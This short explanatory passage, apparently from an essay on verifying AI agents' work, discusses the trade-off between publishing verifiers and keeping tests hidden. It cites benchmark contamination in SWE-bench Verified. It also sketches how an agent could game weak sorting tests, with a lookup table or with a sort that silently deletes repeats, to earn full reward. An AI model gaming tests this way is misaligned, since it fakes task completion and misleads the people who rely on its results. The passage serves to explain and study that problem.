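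Publishing verifiers so that outsiders can audit them also risks exposing them to models during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the correct fix or specific details of the problem description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training. A laboratory could instead give outside auditors private access, but then the public would have to rely on the auditors' reports.

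Hiding the tests from the agent also doesn't make up for missing tests. If the agent couldn't see the three sorting tests, it wouldn't know which lists to put in its lookup table. But it could still earn the full reward with a function that sorts the numbers but deletes repeats, because none of the three lists contains a repeat.
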